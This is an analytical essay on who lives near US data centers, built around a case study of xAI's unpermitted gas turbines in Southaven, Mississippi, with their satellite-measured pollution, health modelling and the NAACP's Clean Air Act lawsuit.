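Thakur and Bradshaw adjusted their results for population, household income, education, land costs, distance to major transmission lines and differences between states. The racial gap remained, so poverty and cheap land cannot fully explain it. In 1987, the United Church of Christ's commission reported a similar result for hazardous waste facilities. The figure for majority-Asian tracts is harder to explain by companies seeking out communities with little power. It may partly reflect the industry's long presence in and around Silicon Valley.

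Gault's list of adjustments does not include population density. Census tracts have roughly similar populations by design, so adjusting for population does little to separate city neighborhoods from farmland. Comparing tracts within the same state does not help much either, because a state like Illinois contains both Chicago and large areas of farmland. If the full analysis has no other measure of how urban a tract is, some of the gap arises because both data centers and people of color are more common in cities.

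Thakur and Bradshaw also separated the very large sites that companies such as Meta and Google are building from smaller "co-location" buildings, which often double as network hubs. The very large sites are mostly in white rural communities. This matters for complaints specifically about AI, because companies build these new campuses for it. The racial disparity seems to come mostly from older, more ordinary data centers, which handle banking, video and websites as well as AI.

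### Sites with pollution permits

Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, studied a narrower sample of 550 data centers with state or federal environmental permits, just under a tenth of the US total. They used an archived EPA screening tool to describe the people living within a mile of each site. About 4 million people live that close, or some 7,300 per site. Compared with the country as a whole, they are disproportionately people of color, but they are not usually low-income.

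The areas around data centers have worse air than the median US neighborhood, with more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot. Within these areas, people of color live with dirtier air than white people do. The differences shrink when Hampton and Nost compare each neighborhood with its own state instead of the whole country. Poorer neighborhoods near data centers do not have dirtier air when compared nationally, but they have more nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot than other parts of their states.

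The data centers may not have caused any of this pollution. The EPA's figures include pollution from traffic, factories and all other sources, as the two researchers acknowledge, and city neighborhoods around office towers would probably have similar levels. The study supports the first step in the campaigners' cumulative burden argument, that many people who live beside data centers already breathe bad air, but it cannot show how much of the pollution the data centers added.

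Permitted sites presumably tend to have more generators than other data centers, so they are a sensible sample for studying air pollution but are not representative of data centers in general.

### Washington, California and what chance would produce

The strongest claims come from studies of single states. In July 2026, the Washington nonprofit Front and Centered published a study of 81 data centers that Inside Climate News described as the first comprehensive look at the state's data centers and their neighbors. The state keeps no official list, so the group made its own. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, counts 124 operating data centers in Washington, so the group's list probably missed some.

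Front and Centered compared its list of data centers with Washington State's Environmental Health Disparities map, which combines pollution, race, poverty and other factors into a score for each census tract. Nearly half of the 81 data centers were in tracts that scored 7 or above, which indicates a heavy burden. The Washington State Department of Health names Front and Centered among the partners who developed the first two versions of the map.

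How notable that share is depends on how the state calculates the score. If the scores are deciles, each covers a tenth of the state's tracts, so 40 percent of tracts score 7 or above. About 32 of 81 data centers placed at random would fall in those tracts. "Nearly half" of 81 is at most 40, and random placement would put at least 40 there about one time in twenty. The real chance of a coincidence is higher because data centers cluster together, so their locations are not independent. If the scores are deciles, the health result is suggestive but weak.

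The study's result on race has a similar problem. Over half the sites were in tracts with the highest proportions of people of color, which is a large disparity if "highest" means the top fifth of tracts but about what chance would produce if it means the top half.

*Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* (Marrinan, 2025), written for the Kapor Foundation, which works on fairness in technology, compared existing and planned data centers in California with the state's pollution map. The median site scored 7 out of 10 for pollution, which placed it among the most polluted fifth of locations. A 7 on this map is therefore worse than a 7 on a decile scale, which would fall somewhere in the top two-fifths.

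Nearly a third of California's data centers were in the tenth of areas with the most diesel pollution, about three times the share expected by chance. This is better evidence than Washington's that data centers are built where the air is already polluted. Marrinan notes that the correlation does not show that data centers caused the pollution or poor health nearby.

Zoning partly explains who lives near data centers. In Bayview-Hunters Point, a mostly Black, Latino and Asian part of San Francisco, nearly 38 percent of the land is zoned for industry, compared with about 7 percent citywide. A company looking for industrial land in San Francisco is therefore likely to end up there, regardless of its attitude toward the residents. The data center company Novva is building a 36-megawatt site in the neighborhood, which already has a wastewater plant, idling diesel trucks and rendering plants.

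Barrow (2025), in *How the Bipartisan Dirty Data Center Boom is Leaving Taxpayers Without Power* (Consumer Federation of America), describes a national study that used ATSDR's *Environmental Justice Index*, a federal ranking of every census tract on 36 environmental, social and health factors. By her account, data centers were not disproportionately in the worst-ranked tracts overall, but there was "a very strong correlation" with social vulnerability, meaning poverty, low education and similar disadvantages. Her evidence is that nearly half the facilities were in tracts above the national median for vulnerability. Since half of all tracts are above the median, that is about what chance would produce, and the figure shows no tendency for data centers to be in vulnerable places.

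### Why the answers differ

Differences between urban and rural sites account for much of the disagreement. Seets and Radde found that 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas, and that 39 percent of the planned ones are in counties that have none today. These figures seem to conflict with *Inside the Urban Machine*, from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, which reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 US data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. The lead researcher, Maurizio Porfiri, said his team had "dramatically challenged" the idea that data centers are rural.

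Both can be right because the definitions differ. Metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, including the farmland at their edges, while the Census Bureau's urban and rural categories follow the built-up area more closely. A data center in a soybean field outside Columbus, Ohio, can therefore be both metropolitan and rural.

The distinction between urban and rural tracts matters because rural Americans are more likely to be white. If rural tracts average 75 percent white, 23 percent of the population is rural, and 58 percent of the population is white, then urban tracts must average about 53 percent white. Tracts as urban as those that received data centers in 2010–2023 would then be about 55 percent white. The tracts that received data centers are actually 50 percent white, so their urban setting explains three points of the eight-point gap with the national average and leaves five unexplained.

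The host tracts of the planned sites are 41 percent rural. By the same calculation, I would expect them to be about 62 percent white, and they are 60 percent. The shift toward rural sites may therefore account for the whole reversal in the table. This adjustment is rough and depends on my assumed 75 percent, but it suggests that Thakur and Bradshaw are right about older data centers, even if density explains part of their result.

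The results also depend on the size of the area studied around a site. A rural tract can extend for many miles, so its average may describe people who never see the data center. Gault mentions a case in Taylor, Texas, where a white family gave the city land for a park next to a Black neighborhood. The city never built the park, and the land is now slated for a data center. If the rest of the tract is mostly white, a tract-level study would count this as a data center in a white area. A one-mile circle would describe the neighbors better, but it would still miss more distant people exposed to exhaust from gas turbines, which can reach another state.

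A study can also miss disparities by drawing too large a circle around each data center. Seets and Radde found that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. A group that large will usually resemble the whole population, so a study using a five-mile radius would tend to find little disparity even if nearly everyone living right beside the data centers were Black.

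Researchers also have to choose whether to count sites, people or megawatts. Data centers that opened in 2010–2023 averaged 21 megawatts, while those opening in 2024–2030 average about 100, according to Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues. At the average densities in their table, a one-mile circle would contain about 12,500 people around an older site and 3,100 around a planned one. Counting neighbors therefore gives most weight to the older urban sites, where more residents are people of color, while counting megawatts gives most weight to the new rural campuses.

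Researchers disagree most about what to adjust for when they measure the racial gap in who lives near data centers. According to Thakur and Bradshaw, utilities often built transmission lines in majority-Black neighborhoods, and data centers now follow those lines. Porfiri's team found that local power generation capacity was the strongest predictor of where data centers go, and that closed coal plants attract new projects because their grid connections remain. If researchers adjust for power lines, they remove the part of the racial gap that those earlier decisions caused.

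That method is right for testing whether today's developers discriminate but wrong for measuring who bears the burden, because a family beside a data center hears the same noise whether the developer chose the site for its neighborhood or for a nearby transmission line. Thakur told Gault that he doubted developers were seeking out communities of color: "It's just how embedded race is with all these other factors." The 1987 commission would still have called this pattern racism, though Zeldin's EPA would not consider it discrimination.

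### What better siting could change

If companies chose their sites differently, they would move the noise and exhaust, but they might not reduce total emissions much. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues separated these two effects when they attributed about 97 percent of the projected growth in data center emissions to scale and about 3 percent to location. Emissions are electricity use multiplied by the average emissions per unit, and the average depends on which regional grids the data centers draw from. Write Q for total use and a for the average. Then

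change in emissions = (mean of old and new a) × (change in Q) + (mean of old and new Q) × (change in a).

The first term is the effect of scale, and the second is the effect of location. If use doubles from 100 to 200 megawatt-hours and average emissions rise from 0.50 to 0.51 tons per megawatt-hour, total emissions rise from 50 to 102 tons. Scale accounts for 0.505 × 100 = 50.5 tons of the 52-ton increase, and location accounts for 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 tons, or about 3 percent.

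The researchers applied this to every announced project and found that emissions in 2030 would be 61 times those of 2024 if companies built them all, which the researchers don't expect. The shares for scale and location would change little if companies built only some of them. The study also found that new data centers shifted toward cleaner grids from 2010 to 2025, making carbon emissions about 4 percent lower and local air pollution damage about 12 percent lower than if the geographic distribution had not changed. The researchers conclude that policies to steer data centers elsewhere would do little to reduce the national total.

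I think this is too strong for local air pollution. The 3 percent describes the effect of the locations companies have announced, not what a government could achieve by changing them. In the paper's regional figures, an extra megawatt-hour causes between 0.41 and 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide and between $3.76 and $17.06 of damage from local air pollution, depending on the region. The average new site causes roughly 0.48 tons and $8.35 per megawatt-hour. If every new data center went to the cleanest region for each pollutant, carbon emissions would fall by about 15 percent, but local damage would fall by more than half. No government would put everything in one region, and the grid there would change if one did, but location still matters much more for local air pollution than for carbon.

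The calculation also divides the country into only 13 regions. Moving a data center from a Black neighborhood to a white suburb of the same city would not change the result, so the 3 percent figure does not measure fairness between neighborhoods.

### The facility or the residents first

All of these studies compare neighborhoods at a single moment, so they share the weakness of the 1987 report. Vicki Been, then a law professor at New York University, addressed this problem in *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 1994. She wrote that the disparities in earlier research might come from siting, from "market dynamics" or from both. To find out which, she went back to the General Accounting Office's landfill study and to work by the sociologist Robert Bullard.

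Market dynamics could turn a mixed neighborhood into a poor Black one after a company builds a landfill there. Residents who can afford to leave do so, and house prices fall. Poorer families move in because of the prices, along with families whom landlords and lenders shut out of better areas. A researcher who finds the landfill twenty years later could wrongly conclude that the company targeted a poor Black neighborhood. If that is what happened, a fair siting process would not keep the burden evenly spread for long, as Resources' *Unpopular Neighbors* points out. Regulators would also have to address housing.

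Later research on other facilities has not settled how much each process contributes. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha tested both explanations on hazardous waste facilities and, judging by the title of the University of Michigan's *Targeting minority, low-income neighborhoods for hazardous waste sites*, favored the siting explanation. But *Meeting Urban Housing Needs*, a working paper by the economists Depro, Timmins and O'Neil, describes the evidence on what happens after siting as mixed. It attributes this to the usual models, which cannot identify how individual households respond to pollution. If a tract's Black share rises from 30 to 40 percent, for example, white residents may have left because of the facility, or Black families may have arrived for unrelated reasons, and census totals look the same in both cases.

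The population near a data center may change after it opens, which is a serious problem for studying older sites but almost no problem for planned ones. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used 2020 census data for both, so for a site that opened in 2011 they describe the neighborhood nine years later. A campus due to open in 2028 cannot have changed who lived there in 2020, unless people were already leaving because of rumors about it. The higher incomes near older sites are hard to reconcile with the idea that data centers drive out everyone who can afford to leave, but the racial gap for 2010–2023 could still have grown after the buildings opened.

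In some places, residents clearly came before the data center. Bayview-Hunters Point was 72 percent Black in 1980, decades before Novva arrived. Rising housing costs unrelated to data centers have since reduced its Black population.

Augusta, Georgia, fits neither explanation well. Officials there authorized a 200-acre, $2 billion data center in 2022. Zakiya Mabery bought a house in a new development ten minutes' walk away without knowing about the project, and two-thirds of the people who have moved into the development since then are Black, according to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026). The 2020 census would miss these residents, and a census taken today would make it look as though the data center's developer had picked a Black neighborhood. The usual market explanation, that people accept a nuisance in return for a cheap house, does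 not apply to Mabery, who says she would never have bought hers if she had known.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would start from a list of every proposal, including those that companies abandoned. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues had to assume that announced sites resemble the ones companies eventually build, and there is some reason to doubt this. TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers* describes an analysis in which low-income areas had more cancellations because their residents resisted more often. If so, completed data centers will be in somewhat richer places than announced ones. Each proposal's entry would need the date the company first sought land and the site's capacity, purpose, and number of generators and turbines.

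For each proposal, researchers would describe the people living within one mile and within three miles of the site, using the last census or survey before the proposal. They would report results by site, by person and by megawatt, because each is a valid measure for a different question. They would also analyze very large campuses separately from smaller urban buildings, so that readers would not mistake a finding about network hubs in Chicago for one about AI.

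The hardest part of studying who lives near data centers is choosing what to compare these places with. The best comparison would be with the other sites on the company's shortlist. Where the shortlist is secret, researchers could use parcels that were large enough, close enough to a high-capacity power line and for sale at the time. They would then compare the chosen sites with both these alternatives and the region as a whole.

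Suppose the residents near the chosen sites were 50 percent white when the company decided, in a region that was 58 percent white. If residents near the alternative sites were also 50 percent white, the company did not discriminate among its options, and the disparity came from where earlier governments and utilities had put industry and power lines. Changing the zoning would then do more good than investigating the company. If residents near the alternatives were 58 percent white, the company passed over whiter places that would have served it equally well, and it would need to explain why. If the reason was race, it would have broken 1991 Principle 2 on any reading.

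To answer Been's question, researchers would use anonymized address records instead of census totals to follow households after a siting decision. They could compare moves near completed data centers with moves near shortlisted sites where no data center was built. If both sets of neighborhoods changed in the same way, the data centers did not cause the change.

Researchers could do the census part of this work now for sites whose first applications are public. They would need help getting the site shortlists, which companies have little reason to publish. A state could ask for the shortlists in the permit application, along with the reasons for rejecting each alternative.

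## The gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

Counting who lives near data centers can miss the people who breathe the exhaust from the power plants that supply them. The best-measured example is a gas-fired plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which xAI assembled from trailer-mounted turbines to run its Colossus 2 data center. Mississippi officials let the turbines run, but the data center and most of the people living where pollution rose most are in Tennessee.

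### Two data centers and a state line

xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok. Its first large data center, Colossus 1, is in Memphis, Tennessee, beside a power plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, issued a permit for 15 gas turbines there. It required equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust.

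Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but xAI put its power supply across the border in Mississippi. In July 2025 a subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, about a mile south of the state line in DeSoto County. It had 18 turbines there by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by April 2026, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Mississippi's records now list 68 delivered units. By July 2026 the fleet could generate about 1.8 gigawatts, more than the largest nuclear reactor in the United States.

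### How a power plant became "mobile"

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, each state writes its own rules for meeting federal standards. Once the EPA approves those rules, federal courts can also enforce them. Mississippi's rules require a permit before anyone builds a new "stationary source" of pollution, but exempt "mobile sources" such as cars and trucks.

On 25 July 2025 an xAI vice president wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for the site. Four days later the department replied in two paragraphs that the turbines needed no permit. It called them mobile because each would stay attached to a trailer, and temporary because each would remain for less than 12 months.

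That letter spared xAI the permitting process that normally applies to a source this large. Before building, a company must show through computer modeling that its emissions will not push air pollution past federal limits. It must also install the best available pollution controls, monitor the air, and accept enforceable limits. The public can comment before the permit board decides. The permanent power plant that MZX Tech is building on the same site went through this process, and its permit requires controls and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides. The temporary fleet emits about five times as much nitrogen oxide as that permit allows for all the permanent turbines combined.

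There is a reasonable argument for treating short-term turbines leniently. A company that needs power for only a few months while it waits for a grid connection may not be able to justify elaborate controls. The EPA accepted a version of this argument in January 2026, when it set looser limits for turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months. Commenters had told the agency that complex controls would defeat the purpose of bringing in turbines quickly.

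The argument is weaker for Southaven, because the time limit applies to each turbine separately. The turbines arrived at different times, so the site will have been occupied for about 23 months when the last deadline passes. In July 2026 Mississippi's environmental commission barred further arrivals and gave each unit an end date, but it did not cap the fleet's total emissions. It let 13 of the 14 units with the best emissions controls stay more than a year, but only until the end of 2026, while most of the dirtier ones may run until between March and July 2027. As a result, the units remaining in January 2027 will emit about 16 percent more nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour than those authorized to run in December.

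### What the satellites measured

The nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides in turbine exhaust, is about 25 kilometers from the plant, in Tennessee. It had reported no data for 2026 by the end of May. The only Mississippi monitor with data for the year is about 530 kilometers away.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) used two satellite instruments instead. NASA's TEMPO scans North America every daylight hour, while the European TROPOMI passes over once a day. Both record how much sunlight nitrogen dioxide absorbs, which scientists use to estimate how many molecules of the gas are in the column of air above each patch of ground.

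The researchers took the average column within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the average for a reference area 10 to 20 kilometers away. They weighted the reference area to resemble the center in land use, traffic and earlier pollution. Calling the difference the local excess, E, they calculated

change = E in 2026 − (E in 2024 + E in 2025) / 2.

Pairing each 2026 scan with scans from the same date and hour in the earlier years removes the normal seasonal cycle. Subtracting the reference area removes changes that affected the whole region.

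From April to July 2026, the local excess rose by 1.10 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter (95 percent confidence interval, 0.58 to 1.66), about half the average column of 2.24 quadrillion near the site in the two earlier years. In August and September the rise was 2.69 quadrillion, and weaker winds explain only about a third of the difference from spring.

Pollution varies from year to year everywhere, so the team also compared Southaven with 655 other urban locations. Each location's score was the difference between its 2026 excess and its 2020–2025 average, divided by the sum of its usual year-to-year variation and the uncertainty in the 2026 figure. Southaven scored 4.63 in 2026, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.68.

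The increase could still have come from something else nearby. TVA runs another gas plant only 1.5 kilometers from the turbines, and traffic or construction might have grown. Several tests make these explanations unlikely:

- The excess did not rise between 2024 and 2025, when construction had begun but no turbines had arrived.
- It grew with the fleet. Each additional 100 megawatts of turbines without the best controls went with a rise of about 0.16 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter.
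- The extra pollution lay downwind of the turbines and was strongest in light winds, as pollution from a single local source should be.
- Two nearby TVA plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported to produce the rise.

I find this convincing evidence that the turbines caused most of the increase. A further test should come soon, because the excess ought to fall when the dirtier units leave. However, the satellite measures pollution through a column of air rather than at the height where people breathe, and the main measurements cover only noon to 4 p.m. They show a large, unusual rise in pollution above these neighborhoods, but they don't show that the air there broke a federal limit.

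### The host county and the people under the plume

Qiang and colleagues defined a hotspot as the area where the column rose by at least 0.5 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter from April to September. About 116,000 people (confidence interval 103,000 to 138,000) live there, including 30,100 children. About two-thirds of the residents are in Tennessee, mostly in the south of Memphis.

Seventy-six percent of hotspot residents are Black, and 27 percent live below the poverty line, compared with 33 percent and 10 percent in DeSoto County, which hosts the plant, and 52 percent and 18 percent in Shelby County, on the Tennessee side. The Tennessee part of the hotspot is 93 percent Black, which implies that the Mississippi part is about 44 percent Black.

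A siting study would represent this case poorly. If it used a list of data centers, it would place Colossus 2 at its Memphis address and could omit the power plant. If it used a list of power plants, it would place the plant in DeSoto County, which has less poverty than the nation. DeSoto's Black share is well above the national average, so a county-level count might show some racial disparity, but it would be far smaller than the disparity in the hotspot.

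A circle around the plant would help only if it were large enough. The turbines are about a mile from the state line, so a one-mile radius, which Hampton and Nost used for data centers with pollution permits, would barely reach Tennessee. In the satellite data, the increase falls by half only after about 3.9 kilometers (2.4 miles). A three-mile circle would include many of the affected neighborhoods but would count people upwind the same as people downwind.

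None of this shows that xAI chose the site because of who lived downwind, since the site's proximity to Colossus 2 is enough to explain the choice. The distributive claim depends on the fact that the people who live with most of the extra nitrogen dioxide are across the border from the state that authorized it.

### What the health models add

To estimate deaths, the researchers had to estimate emissions, because the fleet's hourly emissions are not public. They combined each unit's operating hours from June 2026 with its specifications, assumed it ran at 80 percent of capacity, and calculated emissions of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. A check based on gas deliveries to the site gave 181 to 309 kilograms, so the estimate is plausible.

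They then used a computer model called InMAP to track those emissions through the air. Nitrogen oxides slowly turn into nitrate, a type of fine particle. Using much the same formula as Muller's, they estimated about 4.4 early deaths a year, or about $49 million at the EPA's value of $11.3 million per death.

| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in nitrogen dioxide near the turbines, April–July 2026 | about 49% | Satellite measurements |
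| People in the hotspot | about 116,000 | Satellite measurements and the 2020 census |
| Nitrogen oxides emitted | about 216 kg an hour | Calculation from operating records and an assumed load |
| Early deaths | about 4.4 a year | Air pollution model and earlier health studies |
| Share of deaths outside Mississippi | about 82% | The same model |

The satellite measurements are much more certain than the death estimate. Using a different study of how deadly particles are raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths, and using a simpler pollution model lowers it to 1.5.

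Most of the deaths in the model also occur outside the hotspot. Nitrate takes hours to form, so half the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometers from the site. Tennessee has 35 percent of the deaths, Mississippi 18 percent and other states 47 percent. The estimate leaves out other risks to neighbors, including childhood asthma linked to nitrogen dioxide, ozone, and particles emitted directly in the exhaust. The research therefore gives good evidence that Black neighborhoods in south Memphis have more nitrogen dioxide overhead, but it does not estimate how many residents have become ill.

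A defender of xAI could add that the turbines may do no more harm in total than the power they replace. Counting nitrogen oxides alone, the fleet causes about 3.6 times as much health damage per megawatt-hour as the regional grid. Once sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the damage is about equal, because the grid still burns coal. This is good evidence against the claim that on-site gas is always worse for public health. The neighbors still have grounds to object, because they would not have had this exhaust beside them if xAI had bought its electricity from the grid. The comparison also assumes turbines without proper emission controls, and with them the fleet would do less damage than the grid.

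### Why the control pays only over decades

The missing control is selective catalytic reduction, or SCR. An operator sprays ammonia into the hot exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water:

4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) typically removes about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust. Some of the ammonia it uses, itself a pollutant, can escape, so permits limit that too. Fourteen of the Southaven units have SCR, including seven of the first eight to arrive. All fourteen are on trailers, like the rest. The units without SCR generated about 78 percent of the fleet's electricity from April to July and emitted about 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that adding SCR to those units would prevent 88 percent of the modeled deaths.

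Whether SCR is worth the money depends on how many years of benefits are counted. The researchers evaluated 29 turbines without SCR. Their published results imply that installing it when the turbines were new would have cost roughly $95 million, plus $5 million a year to run. It would avoid about $19.5 million of health damage a year, after allowing for the delay before deaths fall. The table totals these amounts over different periods, in millions of 2019 dollars, with future years discounted at 7 percent.

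| Years counted | Cost of SCR | Damage avoided in all states | Damage avoided in Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18 | 3 |
| 2 | 104 | 35 | 6 |
| 10 | 130 | 137 | 25 |
| 30 | 157 | 242 | 44 |

Most of the cost of selective catalytic reduction (SCR) comes at the start, so the benefits of one year of cleaner air don't cover it. Over ten years the benefits roughly equal the cost, and over 30 years they are about one and a half times the cost. If Mississippi counted only the benefits to its own residents, they would never cover the cost.

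But a turbine keeps polluting after it leaves Southaven. The company that leases these units depreciates its turbines over 25 years and can move them to other sites. In 2017, the South Australian government installed nine similar turbines as an emergency power plant. Private operators leased them for 25 years, and by 2022 all nine were at other power stations. If officials at each site consider only the next 12 months, they will reject SCR each time, and a turbine could run for decades without it.

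Qiang and colleagues therefore recommend emission standards that follow the equipment from site to site. The case for such a rule is strong in a metropolitan area like Memphis but less clear elsewhere. At a planned site in the Texas Panhandle, where the same exhaust would do less damage, the 30-year benefits of SCR exceed its costs at a 3 percent discount rate but fall slightly short at 7 percent. In the meantime, xAI could cut modeled deaths by 20 to 34 percent without buying anything if it ran its cleanest turbines first while producing the same amount of electricity.

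### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue polluters through citizen suits. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave notice in February 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April. They want the court to declare that the companies broke the law, stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

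The NAACP argues that the turbines are not "mobile" sources. Mississippi's rules do not define the term, but federal rules limit mobile sources to motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines are not vehicles because they do not drive anywhere or carry anything. They are not nonroad engines either, because that category excludes engines already covered by the EPA's performance standards for stationary equipment, which apply to gas turbines of this size. The NAACP argues that bolting a turbine to a trailer does not make it mobile when the units weigh at least 200,000 pounds and sit on concrete pads, connected to gas and water lines. It also argues that the law does not exempt a major source of pollution for being temporary.

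The suit also depends on people who live nearby. One member, a cancer survivor with a heart condition, lives less than a mile from the plant and told the court that she worried about the exhaust when she gardened or walked. Her statement is evidence that her daily life has changed and that her fear is reasonable, which can be enough to bring a case, but not that the turbines have made her ill.

On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continued. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early November.

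xAI's best argument is that it asked first. It wrote to the state regulator before the turbines were installed, received a written exemption and relied on it, and the department still maintains that the turbines comply with state regulations. In its motion to dismiss, the company also argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that states have the main responsibility for applying air standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Its broadest claim was that citizen suits are unconstitutional, because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Other companies have tried this, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear two of their cases.

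In June, the Justice Department asked to enter the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the EPA enforces the Act and that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection. It also called the data center "a matter of paramount national security," as Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, over the district court's handling of its request, and sought a pause in the case. In a brief supporting the government on 12 October, xAI told the appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

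The security argument may justify not cutting off the data center's power overnight, but it is a poor reason to leave the exhaust uncontrolled, since xAI runs the same model of turbine with SCR on both sides of the border. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, the NAACP's lawyers pointed out that the department had never disputed that the pollution was illegal. They warned that the department's reasoning would let any White House protect a favored polluter.

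On 19 October Judge Debra M. Brown allowed the government to join the lawsuit but not to end it. She wrote that Congress meant to "allow individuals to sue even when" federal and state governments decline to enforce the law. Within days the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

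On 30 October Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the NAACP has a right to sue under the Act and that citizen suits are constitutional, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. She also held that the turbines are not mobile sources. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that the state's letter did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

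Brown has not decided whether xAI violated the Act, because a motion to dismiss tests only whether a complaint makes a valid legal claim. Her ruling on mobile sources removes much of the company's main defense, but xAI can still contest the facts and argue that trailers on concrete pads are not permanent construction. The state's letter could matter again if the court sets a penalty, because a company that relied on its regulator looks less culpable than one that ignored the rules. A higher court could reverse Brown on any of these points.

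### What the Clean Air Act can deliver

Winning the case would secure part of what the 1991 Principles ask, even though the NAACP's brief does not rely on them.

The Act can satisfy 1991 Principle 2 if the principle only means treating everyone alike, because a permit would require the same controls beside a white suburb as beside south Memphis. The Act offers less if the principle also covers unintentional harm, because the NAACP's two permit claims don't depend on race and it could win without the judge considering who lives in the hotspot.

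The exemption is harder to defend under 1991 Principle 7, which demands an equal part in decisions from needs assessment to evaluation. The state settled the exemption with xAI in four days, without a public hearing. Residents could later comment on the permanent plant, but when they raised the temporary turbines, the department said those were outside the review because they had not needed a construction permit. Enforcing the Act would restore the public's chance to comment on the turbines that are running. The right to sue also gives residents a role in enforcement, which Principle 7 lists as a stage of decision-making. Residents would still not be equal partners, because a regulator can listen to every objection and issue the permit anyway.

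Tennessee residents have even less influence, because Mississippi's officials do not answer to them. A downwind state can ask the EPA to act against a polluter across its border, but the EPA took about two years to decide petitions from Delaware and Maryland, and a mobile turbine can arrive, run and leave in half that time.

The Act offers very little of the compensation and health care that 1991 Principle 9 calls for. Penalties in citizen suits go mainly to the US Treasury, and Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* does not list compensation among the remedies. One violation that ran every day from 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026 would carry a maximum penalty of about $57 million, more than the modeled health damage for a year. The neighbors would benefit if the threat of this penalty made xAI install SCR, but the money would not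 pay for their health care. Residents near the plant filed a separate class action in June over constant noise and vibration. That suit could compensate the people affected more directly, but it concerns noise, and most people in the hotspot live too far away to hear the turbines.

The wording of Bali Principle 15 fits the case least well, because it concerns solutions to climate change and xAI does not present the turbines as one. But its underlying objection to projects that push their costs onto communities and the environment closely fits Southaven. xAI gets its electricity sooner, Mississippi gets the investment, and over 80 percent of the modeled deaths occur in other states. Requiring SCR would make xAI pay to prevent most of that damage. The turbines would still emit carbon dioxide, which SCR does not remove, and the resulting harm would reach people much farther away than Memphis.

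## Who decides: participation, consent and local vetoes

Mississippi's regulator and xAI settled the Southaven exemption in four days, without involving the people exposed to the exhaust. Most disputes over data centers are harder to judge, because residents do get a notice, a few minutes to speak, or a study to comment on. Whether that is enough depends on how much power a principle requires residents to have and how early they get it.

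### Six degrees of participation

The table ranks the possibilities from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What residents can do | What officials can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that a project exists | Anything |
| Comment | Speak or write before the decision | Listen and approve anyway |
| Consultation | Discuss the plan while it can still change, and get a reasoned reply | Approve over objections, with reasons |
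| Equal partnership | Share in the decision itself | Approve if the other partners outvote residents |
| Prior consent | Agree, or not, before work starts | Nothing until residents agree |
| Veto | Stop the project by objecting | Approve if nobody objects |

Prior consent and a local veto differ in what happens when a community doesn't respond. A project that needs consent can't go ahead until the community agrees, so the developer has to find the neighbors and persuade them. Under a veto, the project proceeds unless residents object, so they have to find out about it in time. This difference can decide the outcome in rural counties, where people may hear of a plan a week before the hearing.

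The 1991 and 2002 texts fall at different points on the scale. The First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit called for equal partnership in Principle 7 and mentioned informed consent only in a medical context, in Principle 13. The International Climate Justice Network covered a wider range in Bali Principle 21. It called for the right to participate "effectively," which could mean no more than good consultation, but also for prior informed consent and the right to say "No," the two strongest degrees.

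The Sierra Club takes a position in between. Under its statement on environmental justice, officials would consider a full range of alternatives, "including rejection of the proposed action or plan." Residents could argue for rejection and expect serious consideration, but officials would still decide.

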